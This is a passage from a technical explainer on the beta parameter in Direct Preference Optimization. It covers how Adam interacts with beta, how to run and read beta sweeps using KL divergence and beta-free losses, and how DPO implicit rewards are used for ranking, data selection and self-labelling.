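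Kruzhilov uses the tolerance τ to stand for the combined effect of batch sampling noise, learning rate decay and the limited number of steps. Its value is fitted to the sweep that the model is meant to explain, rather than set in the training code. The observed peak lies between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, and dividing the midpoint by 4.6 gives τ ≈ 0.0006. Fitting the shape of the margin curve gives 0.00064. Kruzhilov points out that this agreement is only a consistency check, because both estimates use the same runs. Another estimate, from the height of the largest margins, is about a third lower than the first.

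β also affects the three components of τ differently. At the start of training, β multiplies the gradient of every pair, so the average gradient and its variation between batches shrink together as β decreases. A smaller β therefore doesn't make the direction of the step noisier, and batch noise alone can't explain why training stalls at small β.

A limited number of steps explains the stall more directly. In the single-pair formula with a fixed amount of training K, the margin at small β is about βK/2, so it falls smoothly towards zero as β does. As β increases, the margin peaks at β ≈ 2.9/√K, where u = 2, and then declines. Because this formula also produces a rise and fall, the one in Kruzhilov's sweep is not specific evidence for a fixed gradient tolerance.

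The smooth version better fits the measurements inside the supposed dead zone. With τ = 0.0006, the stopping model predicts no movement at β = 0.0005 or 0.001, but the average validation margins were 16 and 28 nats, respectively. Kruzhilov accepts that the dead zone is not absolute.

If the limit is the amount of training, the β at which the peak occurs depends on the schedule. In the single-pair formula, quadrupling the number of steps or the learning rate halves this β. A τ fitted to one run therefore can't predict the peak for another learning rate, dataset or model.

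The formula for a fixed K also assumes that g stays constant, but in practice g changes during training. In two of Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs, a whole-batch estimate of g rose from about 250 to about 365 during the first epoch, which roughly doubles g². On HH-RLHF, gradients in the runs with smaller β grew sharply late in training and partly made up for the slow start. Updates on one pair also change the margins of other pairs, which a single-pair calculation leaves out.

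### What Adam cancels

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes the step

−η · m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. It is unrelated to the ε in label smoothing.

To see what happens to the prefactor, write the gradient as β · h, where h contains everything else, including the sigmoid. Then m is β times the running average of h, which we can call m_h, and v is β² times the running average of h², or v_h. Dividing the top and bottom of the step by β gives

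−η · m_h / (√v_h + ε/β)

The prefactor now appears only in ε/β. When that term is much smaller than √v_h, doubling β doubles both the gradient and the quantity Adam divides it by, so the step stays the same. When ε/β is much larger, the step is proportional to β again, as under SGD.

The two terms are equal at β = ε/√v_h, where the step is half its full size. Kruzhilov estimates this threshold from logged gradient norms and the number of trained parameters. At the start of training it was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2 2.7B on HH-RLHF and 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. Both estimates fell as the gradients grew, to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for Mamba-2 and 4 × 10⁻⁸ for Qwen3 by the end.

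Common values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, are far above these thresholds. Even with the higher starting threshold, ε shrinks the typical step by only about 0.1% at β = 0.01. Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which also divides by a running average of gradient size, so the prefactor had little effect on their steps either.

Kruzhilov also trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with AdamW at very small β. The model learned clearly at β = 0.001, but at 10⁻⁶ and below, the loss stayed near log 2 and the KL divergence near zero. The KL divergence is better evidence than the loss that the model did not learn, because at β = 10⁻⁶ even a margin of 1,000 nats would change the loss by only 0.0005.

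But the estimated threshold doesn't fully account for that result. At β = 10⁻⁶ it implies steps at about 60% of full size at the start and 96% at the end. Steps that large should have moved the model noticeably if the β = 0.001 run did. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the estimate describes a typical parameter. A parameter whose gradients are 100 times smaller than typical has a threshold 100 times higher, so its steps could be much smaller.

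### What Adam does not cancel

Adam rescales each parameter's gradient after summing over the pairs in the batch, so it can't remove the effect of β on how much each pair contributes relative to the others. The sigmoid gives a pair at −10 nats 2.7 times the weight of a pair at +10 nats when β = 0.1, and 148 times the weight when β = 0.5. A larger β concentrates training on pairs the model has not yet learned, whatever the optimizer.

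He and colleagues are still partly right under Adam. Raising β within its ordinary range doesn't make the first steps larger, so their claim about stronger updates doesn't hold there, but it does make the updates respond more to the pairs that the model gets wrong.

Adam also leaves the optimum where it was. At an optimum the average gradient is zero, and rescaling zero changes nothing.

Before a run reaches its optimum, Adam can partly compensate for a slow decline in the gradients. If all the pairs saturate gradually and together, m and √v shrink at similar rates, so the steps stay fairly large. An Adam run can therefore keep raising margins after an SGD run with the same gradients has almost stopped. Adam's steps become small when gradients from successive batches point in different directions and cancel in m, or when the schedule reduces the learning rate.

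The cancellation also requires β to multiply the whole gradient. Some developers add a supervised loss on the preferred response to the DPO loss. Raising β then makes the DPO part of the gradient larger relative to the supervised part, and Adam does not remove that change. Gradient clipping can also interfere with the cancellation, because a larger β pushes more batches over a fixed limit. If only some batches exceed it, clipping reduces their influence relative to the rest.

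### Two limiting cases and a test

The following two cases are derived from the loss and Adam's update rule, not from experiments. They assume that the compared runs differ only in β.

In a **converged run**, the policy has reached a finite optimum and is flexible enough to fit the preferences. As in the earlier derivation, u is then the same for every β, and Δ is proportional to 1/β.

In a step-limited Adam run, training stops while u is still well below 1 on nearly all pairs. The sigmoid is then close to one half everywhere, and Adam cancels the factor of β in the gradient, so the parameters follow almost the same path whatever β is. Δ is therefore nearly the same in every run, and u is proportional to β. Doubling β doubles the logged reward margin but barely changes the trained model.

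To see which case is closer, compare the average u on the same held-out pairs in two runs and compute

slope = log(u₂/u₁) / log(β₂/β₁)

This is the slope of log u against log β. It is 0 in the converged case and 1 in the step-limited Adam case. Suppose β rises from 0.05 to 0.2. If u rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the slope is 1 and both models have an average Δ of 2 nats. If u stays at 1.5, the slope is 0 and Δ falls from 30 to 7.5 nats. If u rises from 0.6 to 1.2, the slope is 0.5 and Δ falls from 12 to 6 nats. With three or more values of β, plotting the points is better than fitting one line, because the slope can change along the range.

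A run can have a slope near 0 without having converged. In the stopping model, u = log(β/τ − 1) rises slowly at large β, with a slope of about 0.2 at β = 100τ, where the pairs have saturated but not converged. A network that can't represent the optimal margins may also converge with a slope other than 0. The test applies only when the average margins are positive, and it describes Δ, not the KL divergence.

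The step-limited case is different under plain SGD because the β prefactor remains in the update. Δ is then proportional to β and u to β², which gives a log-log slope of 2. The averages in Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep come close to this at the low end, where u rises from 0.008 to 0.028 between β = 0.0005 and 0.001, a slope of 1.8. Between β = 0.01 and 0.04, the average Δ falls from 75 to 29 nats while u rises from 0.75 to 1.18, a slope of about 0.3.

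## Running a beta sweep and reading its results

People usually choose β with a sweep. They train the same model on the same pairs at several values of β, keep the learning rate and number of steps fixed, and pick the value that gives the best result. Because β also affects each training update, the best value depends on the learning rate and on when the runs stop. People can't choose β by comparing the loss or the reward margin, since both change with β even when the model does not.

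### Kruzhilov's sweep on HelpSteer3

The SGD runs in the last section belong to a larger sweep of fourteen values of β, from 0.0005 to 0.3, all with the same model and peak learning rate. Kruzhilov trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, about 33 million in this case. The runs used 36,299 pairs, a batch size of 24 and six epochs. Kruzhilov measured margins on 1,920 held-out pairs and estimated the KL divergence by sampling eight responses to each of 256 prompts.

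The table gives nine of the fourteen settings, with u calculated from the average Δ.

| β | Average Δ (nats) | u = βΔ | KL per token (nats) | β-free pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.008 | 0.042 | 13.93 |
| 0.001 | 28.1 | 0.028 | 0.353 | 13.46 |
| 0.002 | 122 | 0.24 | 0.833 | 10.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 9.92 |
| 0.005 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.842 | 10.26 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 0.540 | 11.55 |
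| 0.04 | 29.4 | 1.18 | 0.130 | 13.23 |
| 0.075 | 21.9 | 1.64 | 0.066 | 13.36 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 3.7 | 0.010 | 13.80 |

The last column is the average of −log σ(log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)) on the held-out pairs. It contains neither β nor the reference model, so it is the same function for every run.

The logged reward margin, u, rises about 450-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the run at β = 0.3 has the smallest Δ in the table and a KL divergence one hundredth of the peak value. Comparing runs by u alone would therefore wrongly suggest that this run learned the preferences best. At the peak, a KL divergence of 1 nat per token means that the tokens the policy samples are typically 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. At β = 0.3, they are about 1% more likely.

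The runs at β = 0.002 and β = 0.005 lie on opposite sides of the peak. Their average margins are 122 and 120 nats, their KL divergences are 0.833 and 0.842, and their β-free losses are nearly equal. By these measures they are about equally far from the reference, but the reward margin is two and a half times as large at β = 0.005.

However, runs with similar Δ can have very different KL divergences. The runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 have average margins of 28 and 29 nats, but KL divergences of 0.353 and 0.130. The spread between seeds is far too small to explain the difference in KL divergence. A sweep therefore has to measure Δ and the KL divergence separately.

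The KL divergence falls roughly as 1/β over only part of the sweep. Between β = 0.005 and β = 0.2, a 40-fold range, the product of β and the KL divergence stays between 0.0038 and 0.0058. But the run at β = 0.0005 has a KL divergence between those of the runs at 0.075 and 0.2. A team that tried only values from 0.005 to 0.2 would miss this and could reasonably conclude that β sets the KL divergence.

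### The slope test on these runs

For these SGD runs, the slope of log u against log β should be 0 if they converged and 2 if they were step-limited. The averages give a slope of 3.1 between β = 0.001 and β = 0.002, steeper than either. One likely reason is that the gradient of Δ grows during training, so a run that starts moving sooner also speeds up more.

Past the peak, the slope falls to 0.5 between β = 0.0025 and 0.01, then to 0.3 between 0.01 and 0.04. It rises to about 0.6 between 0.04 and 0.3, although β = 0.3 has only one seed. The slope never reaches 0, so no part of the range looks converged.

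The distribution of margins also changes shape with β, which the averages alone don't show. At β = 0.0025, the average margin is 152 nats but the median is 87, because 5% of the pairs have margins above 708. At β = 0.3, the average is 12.3 and the median is 12.0. The slope between β = 0.01 and β = 0.04 is 0.5 when calculated from medians and 0.3 when calculated from averages. Since a few pairs with very large margins partly determine the slope of the averages, it is useful to calculate the slope from medians as well.

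Even a sweep this dense doesn't locate the peak exactly, because the average margins at β = 0.0025 and β = 0.003 differ by no more than the variation between seeds. The fourteen settings took 40 runs, or about 3,000 hours of training at the 12.4 hours per epoch that Kruzhilov reports as typical. The published values come from the epoch with the lowest β-free loss in each run, so the epochs may differ between runs.

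The peak's location probably does not carry over to other set-ups. Kruzhilov also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HH-RLHF with SGD at five times the learning rate. There, β = 0.001 gave a substantially lower β-free loss than β = 0.01, the reverse of the order on HelpSteer3. The model, data and learning rate all changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

### Runs with the same loss and different models

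Kruzhilov then compared runs in which β and the learning rate changed together. On UltraFeedback, one setting used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the other used β = 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005. Averaged over four seeds, their validation losses after six epochs were 0.521 and 0.522. Their KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 nats per token.

The two models also performed very differently on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, Kruzhilov measured length-corrected win rates of 48.6% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.02. Without the correction, the gap was 20 points. The β = 0.02 model also led by about two points on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit. The model that stayed closer to the reference therefore did better on both tests,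 but choosing by validation loss would have favoured the other model, whose loss was 0.0009 lower.

The loss depends only on u, so models with different β and different margins can have the same loss. A margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give u = 1 and a loss of 0.31.

The two runs should end with the same u, although u grows faster at first when β = 0.02. The product of the learning rate η and β is 10⁻⁵ in both runs. Under SGD, a pair's margin Δ grows at a rate proportional to ηβ · σ(−u), so at first Δ grows equally fast in both, and u is twice as large at β = 0.02. This fits the validation losses after half an epoch, which were 0.566 at β = 0.02 and 0.573 at β = 0.01. As u grows, σ(−u) shrinks, so the run at β = 0.02 slows down first and the other catches up.

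In the single-pair calculation from the last section, the slower run would never catch up completely, so something has to stop both runs at the same u. Kruzhilov's explanation is that a run stalls once the steady growth of Δ is smaller than the random changes from batch to batch, and that this happens at the same u whenever ηβ is the same. The runs would also stop at the same u if they reached a finite optimum, because the optimal u doesn't depend on β. The loss curves are compatible with either explanation.

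At equal u, doubling β halves Δ, but it can reduce the KL divergence by more than half. For optimal policies close to the reference, it cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. In the UltraFeedback runs the ratio was between 2.9 and 4.1 throughout training. Kruzhilov repeated the comparison on other data and models:

| Data and model | β | Learning rate | Final validation loss | Final KL per token |
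|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.001 and 0.0005 | 0.521 and 0.522 | 0.814 and 0.278 |
| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.0002 and 0.0001 | 0.583 and 0.585 | 0.085 and 0.008 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 and 0.03 | 0.0003 and 0.0001 | 0.662 and 0.659 | 0.721 and 0.116 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 and 0.015 | 0.003 and 0.001 | 0.661 and 0.659 | 4.056 and 1.325 |

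The tenfold ratio on HelpSteer3 is uncertain. At β = 0.1 the model had moved so little that one of the sampled KL estimates was negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

On HH-RLHF, the two validation loss curves did not coincide, although they happened to end as close together as the others. After the first epoch, the loss was 0.642 at β = 0.005 and 0.671 at β = 0.015. At β = 0.005, it fell to a low of 0.634 in the second epoch, then rose for most of the run to 0.661 at the end. At β = 0.015, it reached its low of 0.650 in the fourth epoch. The final training losses still differed, at 0.62 and 0.53.

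Kruzhilov attributes the failure to noisy pairs, the threefold difference in β and how far both models had moved from the reference. A KL divergence of 4 nats per token means that typical sampled tokens are nearly 60 times as likely under the policy as under the reference. Calculations that treat the gradient of Δ as constant are unlikely to hold that far from the reference. Matching ηβ therefore makes similar loss curves likely under SGD but does not guarantee them.

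### What published sweeps measured

How much we can learn about β from a published sweep depends on whether the learning rate changed along with β, whether anyone measured the KL divergence, and whether the results were still changing when training stopped.

In the original DPO paper's experiment on generating positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues trained with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. They evaluated each run every 100 steps and plotted its average reward against its measured KL divergence from the reference policy. Scoring was easy because a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The plot lets readers compare policies at the same KL divergence, whatever β produced them.

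Much of the later work reports one score for each β. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) varied β to find which value works best for two 7-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback. They followed the open post-training recipe for Zephyr, which had used 0.1, as had Tulu 2, another open recipe. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the trained Mistral model assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

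| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output | 70.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best β is well below 0.1 and that going even slightly below the best value quickly does harm. The scores support this for their recipe, although the dip at 0.05 in the Mistral column suggests differences of a point mean little.

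They did not report the KL divergence for each run, but the ranking column gives indirect evidence of how far the models moved from the reference. A model ranks a pair correctly by probability only if Δ outweighs any preference the reference had for the rejected response. The share of pairs ranked correctly this way rises steadily as β falls, so the margins must have grown. The implicit reward's ranking accuracy rises only from 72% to 77% over the same range, because it depends on the sign of Δ, not its size. The model trained at β = 0.005 ranks best by probability but has the lowest score of the five, so ranking accuracy is also a poor way to choose β.

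Two features of the set-up limit the conclusion. Liu and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its validation loss, so the selected models may have had different amounts of training. The best β also depended on the reference. With the same starting model and data but Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the best value they tried was 1.0, a hundred times higher. The policy and the reference then differ from the first step, so Δ doesn't start at zero and distance from the reference no longer measures how far training has moved the model.

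In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination instead of win rates. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, with all else equal. They then asked 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 95%. The model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, compared with 1,701 after DPO at β = 0.05, 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,595 at 0.2.

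Huang and colleagues treat β as the strength of the KL penalty and attribute the increase to weakening it. Their measurements are consistent with a smaller β moving the model further. The gap between the two highest logits at the first answer token grew from 3.61 before training to 4.07 at β = 0.05, but only to 3.79 at β = 0.2. However, this gap is not a KL divergence and covers only one token.

The paper also allows a rough estimate of the noise. A second comparison with the same model, number of pairs and β = 0.1 lists 1,641 confident errors for standard DPO instead of 1,630. The differences between values of β, 71 and 35 errors, are larger than this difference of 11, but one repeat is weak evidence of how much the count varies.

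Training time had a much larger effect than β. When Huang and colleagues continued standard DPO on Mistral-7B for more epochs, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one epoch to 2,409 after eight, while a fourfold change in β had changed the count by 106. The models in the β comparison were trained for one epoch and were still far from settled, so their ranking describes an early stage of training.

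The largest apparent effect of β comes from online DPO, in which the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a judge model picks the better one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write short stories with β at 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. A separate, larger model compared the stories and produced Elo ratings. In the part of the data that has KL values, the peak rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, a gap of 765 points that corresponds to an expected win rate of about 99%. However, β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

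Raychev and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, which was 10⁻⁶ by default. The run at β = 0.1 reached its highest rating, about 378, at the last recorded step, so it was still improving when the comparison ended. Some of the gap may therefore reflect slower learning at large β, and a longer run could have narrowed it.

The researchers report KL values of 0.061 for β = 0.1 and 0.887 for β = 0.002, but they warn against relying on them. Their original analysis code smoothed the values before saving them, some of the saved values are negative, and the final ratings have no KL values. For these reasons, they do not plot quality against KL divergence or name a safe distance. They do conclude that smaller β values did better within the range they tested.

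A higher rating also may not have meant better stories. In another run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint had the same opening line. The sweep also ended at step 260, before a late decline could show. Between steps 320 and 460 of a run with a different type of judge, β stayed constant and the policy's rating by its own judge rose, but its rating by the separate evaluator fell from 803 to 501.

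Liu and colleagues found the best β between 0.01 and 0.02, Raychev and colleagues got their best result at the smallest value they tried, and the larger β did better in the comparisons by Kruzhilov and by Huang and colleagues. These results are hard to reconcile with a single best β, but they fit together better if quality rises and then falls as a model moves away from its reference. Liu and colleagues would then have covered both sides of the peak, while Raychev and colleagues covered only the rising side and Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback pair was on the falling side. Differences in data and tests could also explain the disagreement. None of these later sweeps compares models trained with different β at the same reliably measured KL divergence, so they can't separate the effect of β from the effect of distance from the reference.

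### A procedure for choosing beta

A β sweep should also vary the learning rate. Under Adam, the size of the early steps hardly depends on β, so the same learning rates can be used for every β. Three or four values of each are enough to start with. Kruzhilov's AdamW runs used learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, which gives an idea of the range to cover. Under plain SGD, using the same learning rates for every β would undertrain the runs with small β, so it is better to fix a few values of the product ηβ and divide each by β to get the learning rate η. If the best result lies at the edge of the grid, the grid should be extended before drawing conclusions.

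For every saved checkpoint, record the following on the same held-out pairs and prompts:

- the average and median Δ, which is the logged reward margin divided by β;
- the KL divergence, estimated from responses that the policy samples, with the same prompts, sampling settings and length limit in every run;
- a pair loss that does not use the run's own β;
- the length of the responses and a score on the task itself.

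Kruzhilov's β-free loss is one choice for the third item. Pairs that the model ranks badly wrong can dominate it. If the rejected response is 100 nats more likely than the preferred one, that pair adds 100 to the total. This easily happens when the preferred response is much longer. Another choice is −log σ(β₀Δ) with the same β₀ for every run, which starts at log 2 whenever the policy begins as a copy of its reference. Either loss makes learning curves comparable, but neither should be used to choose the best run, because both reward larger margins whether or not the responses improve.

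The DPO loss is not a sound basis for choosing β. In the HelpSteer3 sweep, a pair at the average margin would have a loss of 0.52 at β = 0.0025 and 0.02 at β = 0.3, even though the model trained at β = 0.3 had barely moved from the reference model. Removing β from the loss can even reverse the ranking of runs. In a set of Adam runs that Kruzhilov trained on HelpSteer3 with a rescaled form of the loss, the run at β = 0.015 had the lowest standard DPO loss on validation data and the highest β-free loss.

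Then plot the task score against the KL divergence, with one curve for each run, and compare runs where their KL divergences match. Suppose these are the results of two runs (the numbers are invented):

| KL per token | Score at β = 0.05 | Score at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 57 (end of run) |
| 0.4 | 55 (end of run) | not reached |

The final model at β = 0.2 scores two points higher than the one at β = 0.05, but the two runs score the same at a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference model. The run at β = 0.05 therefore moved too far from the reference model, and stopping it earlier or lowering its learning rate should work as well as raising β. If the runs had scored differently at every KL divergence, that would be evidence that β affects which changes the model learns as well as how large they are. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is saved while the learning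 rate is still high, so any close result should be confirmed with a shorter run that completes its learning rate schedule.

Policies with equal KL divergence can behave differently. Liu and colleagues found that a smaller β concentrated very large probability changes on a few tokens, especially the token that ends a response, which led their models to write longer answers. An average over all tokens can hide this, so the comparison should include response lengths and a sample of outputs. If a judge model supplies the task score, a different judge should check the result. Raychev and colleagues compared policies trained with two types of reward model. Their main evaluator rated one type higher, but a second judge preferred that type's stories in only 42 of 80 pairs.

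Training one or two of the runs for twice as long tests whether they have settled. A flat loss curve is not enough to show this, especially at small β. If Δ or the KL divergence changes noticeably with the extra training, the ranking of β values applies only to the original training length.

The last step is to repeat the best few settings with several seeds. Kruzhilov trained one HelpSteer3 setting with eight seeds and found a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate. With that much variation, two single runs of the same setting would differ by 7 points or more about 4% of the time. Averaging four seeds per setting would lower that threshold to about 3.5 points. A grid with one seed per cell can show which region is promising, but it can't rank neighbouring cells whose scores differ by two or three points.

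### Misreadings and the signs that reveal them

| Misreading | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| A higher reward margin means that the model learned more | Dividing the margin by β gives a Δ that is flat or smaller |
| The β with the lowest DPO loss is the best | A pair loss with the same β for every run ranks the runs differently |
| Runs with the same loss curve produced the same model | Their KL divergences or response lengths differ |
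| A loss near log 2 means that nothing happened | Δ and the KL divergence have grown; if both are near zero, the run really did stall |
| A smaller β always moves the model further | The KL divergence falls again at the smallest values, or the order changes with the learning rate |
| The sweep found the best β for this dataset | The best value lies at the edge of the grid, or shifts with the learning rate, training length or reference |
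| A better final score shows that β itself helped | The scores coincide when the KL divergences match |
| A flat loss means that the run converged | Δ or the KL divergence keeps changing in a longer run |
| A higher win rate means better responses | Responses have become longer or repetitive, or a second judge disagrees |

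## Reading and using implicit rewards

A model trained with DPO can also score responses. A response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio, and people use these rewards to rank answers, filter datasets and train other models. Whether β matters depends on how they use the rewards.

In an invented example, three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, have log-ratios of 20, 8 and −5 nats under one trained checkpoint. Both columns below describe this checkpoint, and only the β in the scoring code differs.

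| Quantity | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit rewards of A, B and C | 2.0, 0.8, −0.5 | 6.0, 2.4, −1.5 |
| Best response | A | A |
| Variance of the three rewards | 1.04 | 9.38 |
| Margin of A over B (Δ = 12) | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Predicted probability that A beats B | 0.77 | 0.97 |

Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the ranking of responses to a prompt, the best of n samples and the share of labelled pairs that the model ranks correctly are the same at every β. Margins grow in proportion to β, and variances in proportion to β². Predicted probabilities and losses also change. If an annotator had preferred B to A, the loss on that pair would be 1.46 at β = 0.1 and 3.63 at β = 0.3. Someone who downloads a checkpoint without knowing its training β can still use it to rank responses, but can't interpret its predicted probabilities.

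Models trained at different values of β can rank responses differently. In the sweep by Liu and colleagues, the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 72% to 77% as the training β fell. Rescoring the pairs with a different β, without retraining, would not have changed any model's accuracy.

### What rescaling cannot repair

The implicit reward leaves out β log Z(x), a term in the DPO derivation that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding such a term to a reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so nobody can recover it from the labels or the trained policy.

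Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability on each of two prompts, and β is 1. The true rewards are 5 and 4 on the first prompt and 1 and 0 on the second. On both prompts, the best policy gives the two responses probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. Anyone who ranks all four responses by implicit reward will put the one with a true reward of 1 above the one with a true reward of 4, whatever β they use to compute the implicit rewards.

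This problem affects averages of single rewards but not margins between two responses to the same prompt, where the offset cancels. For responses sampled from the policy, the average implicit reward on a prompt equals β times the KL divergence on that prompt. A high average means the policy has moved far from the reference there, which may or may not have improved its answers.

Implicit rewards also depend on length, because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. If the policy raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02 nats on average, a 100-token response has a log-ratio of 2 nats and a 500-token response has one of 10. If the average change per token is negative and the same for both, the longer response gets the lower reward. Changing β multiplies both rewards by the same factor, so it can't remove the effect of length on their order.

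*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly DPO can favour length. In the HH-RLHF data, preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. Models trained on these pairs and on a summarization dataset gave answers that were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller training β led to longer answers.

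Their remedy adds a length penalty of α per token to the KL-penalized objective. The reward recovered from the resulting policy is β times the log-ratio plus α times the length, again up to the prompt offset. This policy's log-ratio already includes the penalty, so subtracting it again when scoring would penalize length twice. With a standard DPO model, the scorer has to subtract the penalty.

### Reading reward charts

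Hugging Face's TRL library logs the average implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses and the margin between them, all of which include β as a factor. It also logs accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. β cancels out of this comparison. Thinking Machines lists similar metrics for its training tool.

Users can log Δ directly instead of dividing the logged margin by β. An example custom loss in Hugging Face's documentation computes the difference of the two log-ratios as a separate variable before multiplying it by β, and a trainer could record that variable at every step.

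The sign of a reward doesn't depend on β, so the average rewards of the preferred and rejected responses are worth checking as well as the margin between them. A negative average for the preferred responses means that the policy has made them less likely, on average, than the reference did. The margin alone doesn't reveal this, because it can still grow if the rejected responses lose probability even faster. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happened when a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model was trained on UltraFeedback, and the TRL documentation describes it as the typical way that DPO widens the margin.

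### Selecting preference pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) uses implicit rewards to shrink preference datasets. The method computes the implicit reward margin of every pair with an existing DPO model and its reference, keeps the pairs with the smallest margins, and trains a different model on them.

They allow two ways of setting the cut-off. One keeps a fixed share of the pairs, such as the 10% with the lowest margins, and β has no effect because only the order of the margins matters. The other keeps every pair whose margin is below a fixed threshold. A threshold of 1 keeps pairs with Δ up to 10 nats if the scoring code uses β = 0.1, but only up to 3.3 nats if it uses β = 0.3. Only a threshold of zero selects the same pairs at every β.

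In their experiments they kept 10% of the pairs. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO training.

| Dataset | Smallest margins (10%) | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth by 0.9 to 1.3 points on all four datasets. Each gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points that Kruzhilov measured between seeds in another set-up, so the agreement across datasets is better evidence than the result on any one dataset. On Skywork, a random tenth also achieves more than half of the selected pairs' gain over the full dataset.

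Qi and colleagues explain the gain by saying that small margins mark borderline pairs, on which the model is uncertain. However, they rank by signed margin, so the most negative margins come first. If the scoring model agrees with 90% of the labels or fewer, it ranks none of the pairs in the lowest 10% in the labelled order. A margin of −3 means that the model confidently disagrees with the label, and some of those labels may be wrong. Ranking by absolute margin would select the borderline pairs.

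Their loss formula also multiplies the margin by β a second time, although their definition of the reward already includes it. With Δ = 12 and β = 0.1, that formula gives a predicted probability of 0.53 instead of 0.77. This doesn't affect their selection, but anyone who copied the formula to weight pairs or estimate uncertainty would get the wrong numbers.

### Creating new pairs from the model's own responses

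In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a DPO model to label its own training data. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores them with the model's implicit reward. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one in a new pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. DICE then runs DPO again on these pairs and some of the original human-preference data.

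Choosing the highest and lowest scores doesn't depend on β. But in the first round the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues subtracted a length penalty:

score = β · log-ratio − α · length

β now matters, because the ranking depends on the ratio α/β. With α = 0.023, each character costs as much as 0.23 nats of log-ratio if β is 0.1, and 2.3 nats if β is 0.01. They choose α by searching for the value that brings the average length difference closest to zero. This search produced α = 0.023 and a difference of −21 characters. Repeating the search after changing β would make β cancel again, since the best α is proportional to β.

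Reusing an old α with a new β could be costly. Chen and colleagues tested three penalties on a Zephyr model, here using only the newly generated pairs:

| α | Length-controlled win rate | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.32 | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.88 | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.40 | 876 |

Halving the scoring β while keeping α at 0.023 ranks the responses exactly as α = 0.046 does with the original β. A team that did this would build the dataset used for the last row and could lose most of the benefit.

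After two rounds of the full method, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 20.7% for the Zephyr model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 model. The researchers chose the training β by its AlpacaEval 2 score, so those gains are somewhat optimistic. Scores on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark of technical questions, rose from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama 3. The researchers found no further improvement after three rounds.

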